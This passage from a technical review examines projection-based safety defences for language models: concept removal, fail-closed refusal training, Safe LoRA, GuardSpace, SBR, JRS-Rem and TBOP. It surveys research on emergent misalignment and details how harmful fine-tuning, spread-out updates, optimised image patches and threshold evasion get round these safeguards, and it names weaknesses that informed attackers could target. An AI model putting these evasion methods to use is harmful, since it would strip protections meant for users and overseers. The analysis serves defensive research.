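1. The defender removes (0, 1). The prediction drops to 2c, so the error is −u and E[δu] = −1.
2. The surviving part of w is (2, 0), so W_u starts to move in the direction (2, 0).
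3. With a step size of 0.01, W_u goes from (0, 1) to (0.02, 1). The output layer reads the new part as 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so 4% of u's influence is back after one step.
4. If w stays fixed, each further step restores 4% of what is still missing. Half of the influence is back after 17 steps and 87% after 50.
5. Regrowth stops when W_u reaches (0.5, 1). The output layer then reads 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the error is gone.

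The old encoding of u along (0, 1) never changes, because no gradient passes through the removed direction. In a language model, many layers add to the same activation, and training gives every layer before the projection the same push to rebuild u.

The equation also implies that training will bring back a removed concept only if doing so reduces error on the training data. A developer who removes a harmful direction and then trains on harmless data may therefore see little regrowth.

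Stopping training early helps when u is correlated with the wanted features, because the model can recover much of its lost performance from them before it has fully rebuilt u. In a simplified version of the model with a correlation of 0.95, the best stopping point leaves the model relying on u about half as much as before, with 2% of the performance loss still to recover. When the correlation is weak, stopping early gains almost nothing. Fel and colleagues conclude that such removals suit short fine-tuning runs better than pretraining.

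### Chasing the direction

A defender can respond to regrowth by re-estimating the direction and moving the intervention to match. With the bird classifier, Fel and colleagues updated a penalty like this every 50 training steps, which was often enough to keep up with regrowth and raised accuracy on the worst combination from about 85% to 95%. With longer gaps, the background could grow back between updates.

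But each update also brings back the error that drives regrowth, so it restarts the process it is meant to stop. If the defence uses a projection, the update can also damage wanted features. In the example above, u's new encoding overlaps with the direction that carries c. Removing the updated direction, (0.5, 1), gets rid of u again but also cuts the weight on c from 2 to 1.2.

Frequently updating the removed direction can have a worse effect. Fel and colleagues trained a small network with one nonlinear layer before the projection and another after it, and varied how often they re-estimated the direction. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it.

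| | Update every 20 steps or more | Update every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the feature's variation that a linear classifier could predict | 0.90 to 0.93 | at most 0.014 |
| Accuracy just after a new removal | about 0.50 | 0.80 |

With slow updates, the feature kept returning in linear form, and each new removal also erased some of the wanted features. With fast updates, linear classifiers found almost no trace of the feature, but the network still used it almost perfectly, having learned to store it as a product.

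Suppose u is either 1 or −1, and the activation contains u × c, where c is positive as often as it is negative. The average of u × c is then zero for both values of u, so a linear classifier can't recover u. But a later nonlinear layer that also receives c can recover u by comparing the sign of c with the sign of u × c. When Fel and colleagues removed that layer, the network couldn't use the product, and its accuracy fell to chance.

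The table shows one run per setting, and the boundary between slow and fast updates isn't fixed. In a separate set of five runs, updating every 20 steps was already enough to produce the nonlinear code. A defender therefore can't use these results to choose a safe update interval.

Fel and colleagues also trained language models to be less harmful, using penalties rather than projections. In one setup, the penalty came from a linear classifier that detected harmfulness in Mistral-7B's activations, and training could change those activations directly. Mistral's harmfulness score on a set of jailbreak prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.16. The original classifier also became worse at telling harmful answers from safe ones, falling from 0.87 to 0.64 on the same scale as before. New linear classifiers recovered most of that lost accuracy, and nonlinear ones added little.

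So the encoding of harmfulness changed while the model became less harmful. This fits the linear model, because the training never rewarded harmful answers.

### Rebuilding refusal ten times

Regrowth can also work in a defender's favour. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, used it to give models extra ways of refusing. They describe current models as "fail-open", because disabling one refusal direction is often enough to make them comply. They wanted models to fail closed, like a door that stays locked when the power goes out. Their method works in rounds:

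1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Add it to the list of directions found so far, and remove the whole subspace from every layer and token position whenever the model reads a harmful prompt.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts with that subspace removed. At the same time, keep its answers to 4,700 harmless prompts close to those of the original model, with nothing removed.
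4. Start again with the retrained model.

After ten rounds, the finished model runs without any projection, so every route to refusal is available.

On Llama3-8B, Coalson and Hong then removed all ten directions at once and made 200 harmful requests. The attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, each round had removed only the latest direction, so training could reuse the earlier ones. When they removed all ten of that model's directions, the attack success rate reached 97%.

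The comparison model and the main model each had five directions that, when added individually, made the model comply with fewer than 80% of harmless requests. The models differed in what was left after removal, which this count doesn't measure.

The 1% figure is less surprising given that the tenth round trains the model to refuse with all ten directions removed. Whatever produces those refusals must lie outside the ten. Directions six to ten barely activate on harmful prompts, with cosine similarities near zero. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds produced some nonlinear form of refusal, which would resemble the product code in Fel and colleagues' small network. The experiment is therefore good evidence that refusal can survive the loss of ten directions, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model contains ten separate safeguards.

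The method also helped against jailbreaks, with an average success rate of 1.6% across five models and six attacks. Coalson and Hong optimised three of the attacks, including GCG, against each defended model. The worst result came from FlipAttack, which rearranges the words of a request and was not tuned to the target. It succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma2-9B, compared with 82% before the training. Two rival defences cut its success rate to zero on the same model.

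On Llama3-8B, the six jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58%, and none suppressed all five. But unlike Wollschläger and colleagues' version of GCG, these attacks weren't designed to suppress particular directions, so the result doesn't show that an informed attacker would also fail.

### Removing a harmful trait during fine-tuning

Coalson and Hong trained for the behaviour they wanted to restore. With a projection defence, the training data may instead encourage the behaviour that the defender is trying to remove.

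Most of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with concept ablation fine-tuning, which projects unwanted directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. They found the directions by comparing the original model with a fine-tuned one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the method cut misaligned answers by a factor of about ten.

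Nadaf ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with directions estimated before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers under two descriptions of their author, one reckless and one cautious, and used the differences in its activations to find a four-dimensional subspace at each of three layers. After fine-tuning on bad advice in one field, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. None were misaligned when these subspaces were removed during fine-tuning, compared with 27.5% when random subspaces of the same size were removed.

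Nadaf reports that the misalignment did not return during a second pass through the data. This is the best evidence here for removing a trait during training, but the model also failed to learn the bad advice, and its score for giving that advice fell from 0.902 to zero. The projection may have kept training on bad advice from causing general misalignment, or it may have stopped the model from learning anything from the data about how to behave badly. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A company that fine-tunes models for customers would accept the second effect if the data were harmful, but less readily if the projection also blocked legitimate tasks, such as writing a villain's dialogue.

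Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, kept the narrow task and saw the misalignment return. They chose 20 sparse-autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and repair misalignment, then penalised any change in these features towards misalignment during fine-tuning. They wanted the model to learn to give incorrect financial advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere.

After one pass through the data, the misalignment rate was 40% without the penalty and 2.8% with a very strong one. However, 12% of the answers were incoherent with the very strong penalty. A moderate penalty cut misalignment by 93% on average across six fields, with little loss on the narrow tasks. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually came back, even with strong penalties.

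They considered three explanations. The features might have changed their meaning, later layers might have learned to work around the penalty, or the misalignment might have moved to other directions at or before the penalised layer. Their tests mostly support the last one:

- The autoencoder still described the activations well, so the features had probably kept their meaning.
- Misalignment returned even when they froze all the later layers.
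- Replacing the activation at the penalised layer with the original model's, for each token of the answer, eliminated the misalignment.
- A new search at the same layer found further features that could control misalignment. Penalising these together with the original 20 kept the rate lower.

This is the clearest example of a language model learning a harmful trait by another route. However, a penalty is weaker than a projection, because a penalised feature can still grow if training incurs some of the penalty. The 20 features may also have covered less of what mattered than Nadaf's subspace did. The contrast between the two results therefore doesn't show that the effect of projection is permanent. Nadaf's test ran for two passes on one model, and nobody chose data to get round the projection.

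Small changes to the intervention can also have large effects. When Nadaf removed the same subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% with no filter. The model may still have reached that subspace by sending different inputs through weights that already wrote to it. The two experiments also trained different sets of weights, so the comparison isn't exact. Nadaf also cites work by Drake and Eberstadt in which pushing activations away from a misalignment direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the push drives the activation past zero along that direction, and that training then compensates for it. Projection stops at zero, and it reduced misalignment in their tests.

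### An attacker who can't train the model

Training can therefore reach at least some other routes to a removed concept. But in each case where a removed concept returned, the weights had changed, and an attacker who controls only inputs can't change the weights.

Two of Fel and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious limitation. Projection worked well on the bird classifier as long as the image model stayed frozen. In their small network, a nonlinear classifier could detect the unwanted feature almost perfectly just after the first removal, so a nonlinear trace of it was there from the start. The network itself couldn't use that trace at first. In the five runs with updates every 20 steps, accuracy after each new removal stayed near the level possible without the feature for the first few hundred steps, until the later layer had learned to use the trace.

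Neither test included inputs chosen to defeat the projection, and a large language model may already have other routes around a removed direction that a small network lacks. Wollschläger and colleagues found several fairly independent refusal directions in ordinary chat models that nobody had trained to have them. Only attacks on a fixed, projected model can show whether the same is true of harmful behaviour. An attacker who can train the model has an easier task, because training on harmful examples produces the error that makes a removed direction grow back.

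## Can projection stop an attacker who supplies the fine-tuning data?

A company that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data runs the training code, so it can limit how the weights change even if it misses harmful examples hidden among ordinary ones. According to *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), removing refusal takes ten to a hundred harmful examples.

The usual training method is LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and learns an update ΔW = BA, where A and B are much smaller than W. With eight rows in A and eight columns in B, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. A defence has to constrain ΔW while harmful examples keep training the model to rebuild whatever the defence removes.

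### Filtering what an update writes or reads

After fine-tuning adds an update ΔW to a layer's weights W, the layer computes (W + ΔW)x for input x. Safe LoRA multiplies ΔW by a projection on the left, which restricts what the update can add to the layer's output. GuardSpace multiplies ΔW by a projection on the right, which restricts the parts of the input that the update acts on.

For Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues take two versions of an open model, one with safety training and one without, and subtract their weights to get V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. They assume that the directions V writes to are associated with safety. After the customer's training ends, they project the update onto those directions:

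ΔW′ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀΔW

They apply the projection only in layers where the original and projected updates differ by more than a threshold. In practice they mostly use a faster approximation, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.

The approximation isn't really a projection. For example, let V be a two-by-two matrix with 0.3 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its columns span the whole plane, so the exact formula leaves every update unchanged. But ‖V‖ is 0.316, so C multiplies one part of the update by 0.28 and the other by 0.03, which mainly makes the update smaller. Real matrices may behave differently. The exact formula also reduced harmfulness in Hsu and colleagues' tests, so V there was either missing some directions or hard to invert accurately. Still, any test of Safe LoRA has to check whether it does better than shrinking the update.

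GuardSpace doesn't need a model without safety training. Zhang and colleagues run 520 harmful prompts through the model and record the inputs to each layer. They then build a projector P that keeps only the directions in which these inputs have no component. The fine-tuning update BA becomes BAP, so it acts on Px instead of the layer's input x. For the recorded prompts, Px is zero at every adapted layer, so the update has no effect and the model processes them exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

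Suppose two harmful prompts produce the inputs (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The projection P then keeps only the third number of any input. A film review with the input (1, 1, 4) reaches the update as (0, 0, 4), so the model can still learn from it. A new harmful prompt with the input (2, 2, 1) reaches the update as (0, 0, 1). An attacker can use this remainder to change the answer, and an informed attacker would want training examples that exploit it.

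Even for the recorded prompts, the guarantee is probably approximate. If each of the 520 prompts has at least eight tokens, a typical layer in Llama-2-7B receives more input vectors than its 4,096 dimensions. There may then be no direction orthogonal to all of them, and the method has to treat very small values as zero.

GuardSpace also changes where training starts. It splits each weight matrix into components, freezes those that matter most for harmful prompts, and uses the customer's data to adjust the 128 that matter least.

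### What the developers tested

When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and nothing else, the attack success rate rose from 3% to 96%. Safe LoRA brought it back to 3% and restored the model's chat-quality score to 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 originally. One would expect these results if Safe LoRA had removed nearly all of the update. Removing that much does no harm when the customer's data contains nothing worth learning.

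A mixture of harmful and useful data is a better test. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat trained to summarise dialogues. Hsu and colleagues count answers without a refusal phrase, while Zhang and colleagues measure the percentage of answers that a moderation classifier flags (the harmful score).

| Defence | Tested by | Harmful share of data | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
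| Safe LoRA | Hsu and colleagues | 9% | 45% | 9% |
| Safe LoRA | Zhang and colleagues | 10% | 51% | 18% |
| GuardSpace | Zhang and colleagues | 10% | 51% | 4% |

Safe LoRA did worse in its competitors' tests, and worse still when the task was maths problems instead of dialogues. On maths, it lowered the harmful score only from 56% to 36%, while GuardSpace lowered it to 3.6%. When 20% of the maths data was harmful, the harmful score was 41% with Safe LoRA and 2.4% with GuardSpace.

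GuardSpace didn't hurt performance on the useful tasks, averaging 64.4% across four of them, compared with 62.7% for ordinary LoRA. Most of the protection came from the projector. Removing it raised the harmful score on the maths task to 52%, while removing only the special starting point raised it to 5.2%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a random projector, but attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time from the first epoch (one pass through the training data). With no projector, success passed 20% only after about seven epochs. The random projector is a poor control because it did much worse than no projector, which suggests it probably damaged the model.

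The projector seems to generalise to harmful prompts it wasn't built from. Building it from 220 prompts instead of 120 cut the harmful score from 24.8% to 4.4%. In another test, Zhang and colleagues built the projector from hateful prompts about gender, race and religion, then used hateful prompts about disability to test it. The harmful score was 0.59%, the same as before fine-tuning. This is encouraging, but all of these prompts were hate speech from one dataset. A customer's requests for help with chemistry would be less similar to the prompts used to build the projector.

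In all these experiments, the attacker mixed in harmful examples without adapting them to the defence. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who understand Safe LoRA might get around it.

Independent results for a similar method, SaLoRA, are also discouraging. SaLoRA keeps the effect of an update perpendicular to features that the model uses for safety. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when 5% of the training examples were harmful, SaLoRA reduced attack success rates from 94–96% under ordinary LoRA to only 84% on a Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model. SaLoRA worked well with harmless data, and the Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests. So it may help a customer who would otherwise weaken the safeguards by accident, but it offers little protection against a deliberate attack.

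### Is there a safety subspace to protect?

Safe LoRA assumes that the weights contain a subspace for safety, separate from what the model needs for other tasks. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters.

They took the same difference between aligned and base weights that Safe LoRA uses and ranked its directions by size. They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful answers. The top-ranked directions did not contain a larger share of the harmful updates than of the maths updates. Keeping only the part of an update along these directions preserved more of its effect than keeping a random part of the same size, but this held for both maths skill and harmfulness. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour.

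Next, they trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data and tried to filter out the harm. For Llama-2 7B, this training raised maths accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08 on a five-point scale. When they used the alignment difference to filter out half of the directions, accuracy was 25% and harmfulness was 2.15. A filter made from random directions gave the same figures.

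Perhaps the safety subspace lies somewhere else. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates directly. For each update, they found the smallest set of perpendicular directions that accounted for a chosen share of its total squared size. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ hold these directions for two updates, with k₁ and k₂ columns, the overlap is

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, so a large value may be due to chance. For example, a floor and a wall share one direction, along the line where they meet. Their overlap is 1/2, which is less than the 2/3 expected of two random planes in three dimensions.

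The updates from safety training and harmful fine-tuning were never the pair that overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, they should have been, because both kinds of training should change that subspace, in opposite ways. In the comparison with ordinary alignment training, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. In models that Ponkshe and colleagues had trained only for safety, the safety and maths updates overlapped most.

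This is strong evidence against the assumption behind Safe LoRA, but it doesn't show that every projection would fail. The overlap measure compares whole subspaces and could easily miss one important direction. If two updates share 99 of 100 directions, their overlap is 0.99 even if the remaining direction controls refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusal in a particular model, but they dispute that safety has a stable subspace of its own that a defender can edit without affecting other skills.

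GuardSpace is less exposed to this criticism because it doesn't rely on locating safety in the weights. It relies on harmful prompts producing inputs that don't fully overlap with those from useful prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the activations for the two kinds of prompt overlap heavily, which could have made useful tasks harder to learn under GuardSpace. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the remaining directions are sufficient for learning those tasks.

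### Attackers who know about the filter

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct tests of defences that restrict weight updates. One defence they tested was layer freezing, which sets the update to zero in chosen layers. This is a projection in weight space that removes a very large number of directions at once.

To choose which layers to freeze, they fine-tuned a model on harmful examples and then replaced its activations, one layer at a time, with those of the original model. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal came back when they replaced the activations around the middle of the network. They therefore froze the first 18 of 32 layers and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. Refusal still fell from at least 92% to at most 1%, and the same happened in five other models. In Llama, the layer at which the original activations restored refusal moved from 15 to 27 or 28.

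So the attack shifted to layers that the defence didn't protect. The attacker didn't need to plan this, because ordinary training on ordinary harmful examples was enough. Some answers did become less harmful. Across the six models, the share of answers that a safety classifier rated safe despite containing no standard refusal rose from 7% to 30%.

Freezing worked when there was very little harmful data. Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing after training on five or ten harmful examples, but not after 25. In mixed data, the refusal rate stayed between 74% and 92% when 5% of the examples were harmful, and fell to between 8% and 14% when 15% were. Freezing would protect a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by mistake, but a malicious customer can add more.

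Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that removes the two largest directions from each finished update. After short fine-tuning runs on four models, it brought refusal back to between 76% and 100%. But when Llama-3.1-8B was trained for eight epochs instead of three, the repair recovered only 35% of the original refusal rate. When an attacker who knew about the repair spread the update evenly over all the directions available to it, the repair recovered nothing, and a safety classifier rated at least 94% of the answers unsafe.

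They also compared a projection like Safe LoRA's with shrinking the whole update by a matching amount. The projection did better against ordinary attacks, but no better than shrinking against two adaptive attacks, including the one that spread the update. The safety directions therefore added nothing against these attackers, which fits both the arithmetic of the approximation and Ponkshe and colleagues' results.

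However, the attacker who spread the update had to change the training objective, which a customer who only uploads data can't do. The test better fits someone who trains an adapter (the pair of matrices A and B) independently and sends it to a company to host. The spread updates were also so unusual that a detector could separate them perfectly from 75 harmless fine-tunes, but it missed 11 of the 14 cases in which the repair failed, ten of them ordinary fine-tunes.

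*LoRA-Patch* (2026) reports a less discouraging result for a defence that steers along known directions to neutralise adapters with hidden backdoors. An informed attacker trained adapters to preserve the original model's refusal directions, so that the defence had less to detect. This weakened the defence against all five backdoor attacks tested but did not defeat it. This attacker also controlled the training objective. GuardSpace most needs to be tested against a customer who knows about the projector and chooses data accordingly, and none of these studies does this.

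### Are harmful directions everywhere?

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Anchor* that blocking particular directions is hopeless because a model has too many routes to harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on data that was 10% harmful and found that, with existing defences, the harmful score rose above 30% within ten epochs.

They compared Lisa, Vaccine, Booster and DeepAlign, none of which uses projection. Some of these defences are also weak. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports one set of attacks with a success rate of 75.5% against Vaccine and 63.5% against Booster, compared with 44.5% against a model with ordinary safety training.

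Lu and colleagues then trained on harmful examples while penalising the distance between the new weights and the original ones. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. This is possible because the weights can change a lot without moving further from their starting point. In two dimensions, for example, (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.88) are almost equally far from the origin but 1.26 apart. The result counts against defences that limit distance, but it doesn't directly test projection, which limits direction.

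Lu and colleagues' experiment with random directions is more relevant. They restricted each update to ΔW = BAᵀ, where A is a fixed random vector and B is a trained vector. The harmful score exceeded 65% for all eight random choices of A they tried. The eight updates were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities below 0.01 in absolute value. They conclude that harmful directions are everywhere, so an attacker can always find one that the defender hasn't blocked.

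Fixing A restricts training much less than it appears to. Each update depends on its input x only through one number, Aᵀx, but training can still choose every entry of B, the vector which that number multiplies. For one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, B has 4,096 entries. If every linear layer of Llama-3.1-8B has such an update, as in the paper's standard set-up, training can adjust about 1.4 million numbers.

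The low similarities also tell us very little, because the similarity of two such updates is a product:

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = cos(A₁, A₂) × cos(B₁, B₂)

Two random vectors with 4,096 entries are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the first factor is close to zero whatever training does. The updates would therefore have looked unrelated even if all eight runs had learned the same B. In that case, removing B's direction from the updates' output would have stopped all eight. Lu and colleagues report the similarity of the whole updates but not of the Bs, and they didn't test the random restrictions against a projection defence.

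They also prove that a random A almost always leaves some way to start reducing the error on harmful examples. As they acknowledge, the proof covers only the first small step. They extend it to defended models by assuming that the defence blocks few directions, but GuardSpace may block most of them. With its projector in place, the update depends on AᵀPx, which is zero for the defender's harmful prompts for any A.

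Their conclusion may still be right. Lee and colleagues' attack survived the loss of 18 whole layers, and the misalignment that Ustaomeroglu and Qu suppressed came back through other features. Both results are better evidence that training can get around a blocked region than the random restrictions are, but neither shows that it can get around every projection.

### Fixing the output instead

Lu and colleagues had a reason to stress the weaknesses of existing defences, since they propose a rival called Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR). SBR lets the weights change freely but is meant to keep the model's final activation from changing on a few harmful prompts, called anchors. The next-token scores depend only on the final activation, so if it stays the same, the scores do too, however the earlier layers have changed.

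Before fine-tuning, the defender records the final activation h_ref(x′) at the last token of each anchor prompt x′. Training then minimises

ordinary training error + λ × average of ‖h(x′) − h_ref(x′)‖² over the anchors

where h(x′) is the current activation and λ is usually 50. With eight anchors, the average harmful score across four tasks was 5.7%, compared with 70.7% for undefended fine-tuning, and performance on the tasks was about the same. Even a single anchor reduced the score on one task from 67.8% to about 6%. Applying the same penalty at an earlier layer left the score above 50%, presumably because later layers could undo its effect.

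Lu and colleagues attribute the success of a single anchor to harmful prompts lying close together in the final activations. The harmful prompts' average squared distance from the anchor was about 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts came from a film-review sentiment task, so they probably differ from questions about bombs in format as well as harmfulness. Harmless questions about chemistry would have made a fairer comparison.

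SBR kept the harmful score to 7.3% when the share of harmful data rose to 30%. Against a backdoor attack that used a trigger word, it kept the harmful score with the trigger to 4.7%, compared with 65.7% without a defence. Neither test used an attacker who knew about the anchors or designed the data to get around them. No informed attack on SBR appears to have been published since the paper came out in May 2026, but the method is so new that this is weak evidence of its strength.

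The penalty has at least one obvious weakness that an informed customer could examine. It directly controls only the activation that produces the first token of the reply, and a harmful answer can begin the same way as a safe one.

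## Have defences that project activations survived informed attacks?

Projection defences should do best against attackers who control only inputs, because these attackers can't retrain the model to get around the projection. Researchers have proposed several such defences, mostly for vision-language models, which process images as well as text. In the most detailed test with informed attackers, of a defence called JRS-Rem, knowing about the defence gave attackers almost no advantage. But the attack was weak, and a similar defence gave almost no protection when its own developers attacked it.

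### How JRS-Rem works

Adding an image to a harmful request makes many vision-language models more likely to comply, even if the image is blank. Wei and colleagues think that the model still recognises the request as harmful, but that the image moves its activations into a state where it doesn't refuse. As evidence, they point out that jailbroken replies often contain safety warnings. JRS-Rem tries to undo the movement:

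1. In advance, compute the difference of means (jailbroken minus refused) from the last-token activations for 50 requests of each kind, and scale it to length one. This gives the jailbreak direction d, with a separate d for each layer.
2. When a request arrives, process it with and without its image. The difference between the two activations, Δh, is the image-induced shift.
3. Compute s = d·Δh, which is how far the image moved the activation along d, and divide it by the length of Δh.
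4. If the result is above 0.2, replace the activation h with h′ = h − sd.

Suppose an image shifts the activation by 10 units, of which 4 are along d. The ratio is 0.4, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so JRS-Rem subtracts the 4 units and leaves the rest of the shift. Wei and colleagues chose 0.2 because the ratio tends to be above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless requests.

JRS-Rem resets the component along d to the value it has without the image, rather than to zero as a plain projection would. This preserves any tendency to refuse that comes from the text, but it also means that JRS-Rem can't stop a jailbreak written entirely in text, since the text is the same with and without the image. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. An informed attacker could therefore ignore the image and use a text jailbreak, so JRS-Rem can at most stop images from making jailbreaks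 easier.

### Results against ordinary attacks

The main benchmark, HADES, contains 750 harmful requests paired with images. When each image combined a generated picture with harmful keywords, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 84.9% of the requests. JRS-Rem reduced this rate to 12.4%. Removing an equal amount along a random direction left the rate at 84.2%, so general damage to the activations doesn't explain the improvement. Wei and colleagues also pushed activations along d for requests that the model had refused, and between 68% and 80% became jailbreaks. With random pushes of the same size, at most 1.6% did.

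The direction transfers well across datasets and types of harm. Directions estimated from two other datasets reduced attack success on HADES to 13.2% and 13.6%. HADES has five categories of harm, and a direction estimated from any one of them worked almost as well on the other four as the original. For example, the direction from requests about harming animals cut attack success on financial harm from 90.7% to 25.4%, compared with 23.3% for the original direction. Ordinary performance barely changed, and the score on a science test stayed at 64.0%.

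JRS-Rem did worse when the text was harmless and only the image conveyed the harmful request. On LLaVA, it reduced attack success from 67.0% to 35.3%. This may be because JRS-Rem restores the value from the text-only run, and harmless text gives the model no reason to refuse. However, attack success fell below 10% on two other models, so this can't be the whole explanation.

These results all concern existing jailbreaks, so they don't show what an attacker could find by searching for an image that works in some other way.

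### The informed attack on JRS-Rem

Wei and colleagues tested this with a white-box attacker who knew the directions, the threshold and the removal rule. The attacker could replace the top quarter of each image with a patch, but had to use the same patch for 100 HADES requests. The search rewarded patches that made LLaVA start to comply, and penalised shifts that came close to the threshold or crossed it. They tried three penalty strengths. The table also includes their results for ordinary images without a patch, from the larger test set.

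| Attack | No defence | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, no patch | 84.9% | 12.4% |
| Uninformed patch | 79% | 12% |
| Informed patch, weak penalty | not tested | 14% |
| Informed patch, medium penalty | not tested | 6% |
| Informed patch, strong penalty | not tested | 12% |

The test meets some important criteria from the earlier list. The attacker had full knowledge of the defence, and the search ran through the removal step, using a smooth approximation of the on-off threshold. Many of the broken defences described earlier were never tested against an attack this well matched to them.

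But the patch doesn't seem to have helped even when there was no defence. LLaVA complied with 84.9% of requests paired with ordinary images and 79% of those paired with patched ones. The two samples differ, and 100 requests are too few to show that the patch made the attack worse. These results also don't show that the search could turn a refusal into a jailbreak, so its failure against JRS-Rem is weak evidence that the defence is strong. Wei and colleagues could settle whether the patch helps by reporting results for the same 100 requests without it.

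With the medium penalty, one of the informed attacks succeeded only half as often as the uninformed attack, so it clearly failed as a search.

All three informed attacks used a penalty to keep JRS-Rem from switching on, and this may have made them less successful. The weakest penalty gave the highest success rate, though only by two requests. An attacker could instead let JRS-Rem switch on, accept the loss of the shift along d, and look for an image that produces a harmful answer through the remaining directions. This would test whether the model can reach the same harm another way, but Wei and colleagues report no informed attack without the penalty.

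Avoiding the threshold might also be easier than these results suggest, because it applies to the share of the shift that lies along d, not the amount. For example, JRS-Rem removes 3 units along d when the total shift is 10 units (a ratio of 0.3), but leaves all 3 when the total shift is 20 units (a ratio of 0.15). It is an open question whether an image can produce the larger shift without disrupting the model's answer.

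Mitra (2026) makes a related argument in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*. If a defence decides whether to act by checking activations at a single layer, an attacker can get past it with an input whose activations look harmless at that layer. JRS-Rem checks many layers, which should make this harder, but nobody has measured how much harder.

The attacker was also limited to a universal patch covering at most a quarter of the image, whereas someone who wants one particular answer can tailor the whole image to it.

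The sample is also small, so a result of 14 out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate from about 9% to 22%. An attacker could also try all four patches on each request. This would succeed on between 14 requests, if every patch worked on the same ones, and 44 (14 + 12 + 12 + 6), if they all worked on different ones. Wei and colleagues don't report the overlap.

The result therefore supports only the claim that, with one shared patch, knowing about JRS-Rem gained this attacker at most two extra answers in 100. A stronger test would drop the penalty, optimise the whole image separately for each request, and increase the effort until the success rate stopped rising. It should also include a run with a random direction removed.

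The result would be easier to interpret on a newer model, because most of the requests succeed on LLaVA before the attacker does anything. Without any defence, Qwen3-VL-8B complied with only 2.4% of HADES requests. If an optimised image raised that figure substantially, the increase would clearly be due to the search, and researchers could measure how much of it JRS-Rem prevented.

### A projection that barely slowed an attack

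Han, Seol and colleagues (2026) propose a defence called TBOP, which is closer to a plain projection, in *Two Birds, One Projection*. They pair many text prompts with a blank image and record how the image shifts the activation at the last layer. They find the 32 directions that account for most of these shifts and project them out, without any threshold. They argue that the shifts are a side effect of attaching an image encoder to a language model, so removing them should improve both safety and ordinary performance.

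TBOP worked well against ordinary harmful images. On MM-SafetyBench, another set of harmful requests with images, it cut attack success on a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model from 38.9% to 5.1%, and scores on ordinary image tasks rose. When Han and colleagues estimated the directions from harmless questions alone, attack success was still 36.5%, compared with 7.1% when they used harmful requests alone. The protection seems to depend on something specific to harmful requests, and not just on correcting a general side effect of images.

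Han and colleagues also optimised images against the defended model, using the same procedure as for the undefended one. The attacker could change each pixel's brightness by up to a quarter of its full range, or by any amount in a second version of the test.

| Model | Limit on changes | No defence | TBOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | A quarter of the range | 82.3% | 78.1% |
| LLaVA 7B | None | 78.0% | 74.6% |
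| LLaVA 13B | A quarter of the range | 60.6% | 60.0% |
| LLaVA 13B | None | 60.0% | 59.6% |

Every score is lower with TBOP, and Han and colleagues conclude from this that it suppresses these attacks. But the reductions are far smaller than those on MM-SafetyBench, and on the larger model they are less than one point. An attacker who optimised images against the defended model was almost as successful as without the defence.

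Han and colleagues label these numbers attack success rates in the table's caption but describe them in the text as average scores from a toxicity detector. They also don't state whether the search ran through the projection. If it didn't, a better-informed attack could do better. The attacks with no limit did slightly worse than the limited ones, which shouldn't happen if the search is working properly, so these figures may understate what an attacker could achieve.

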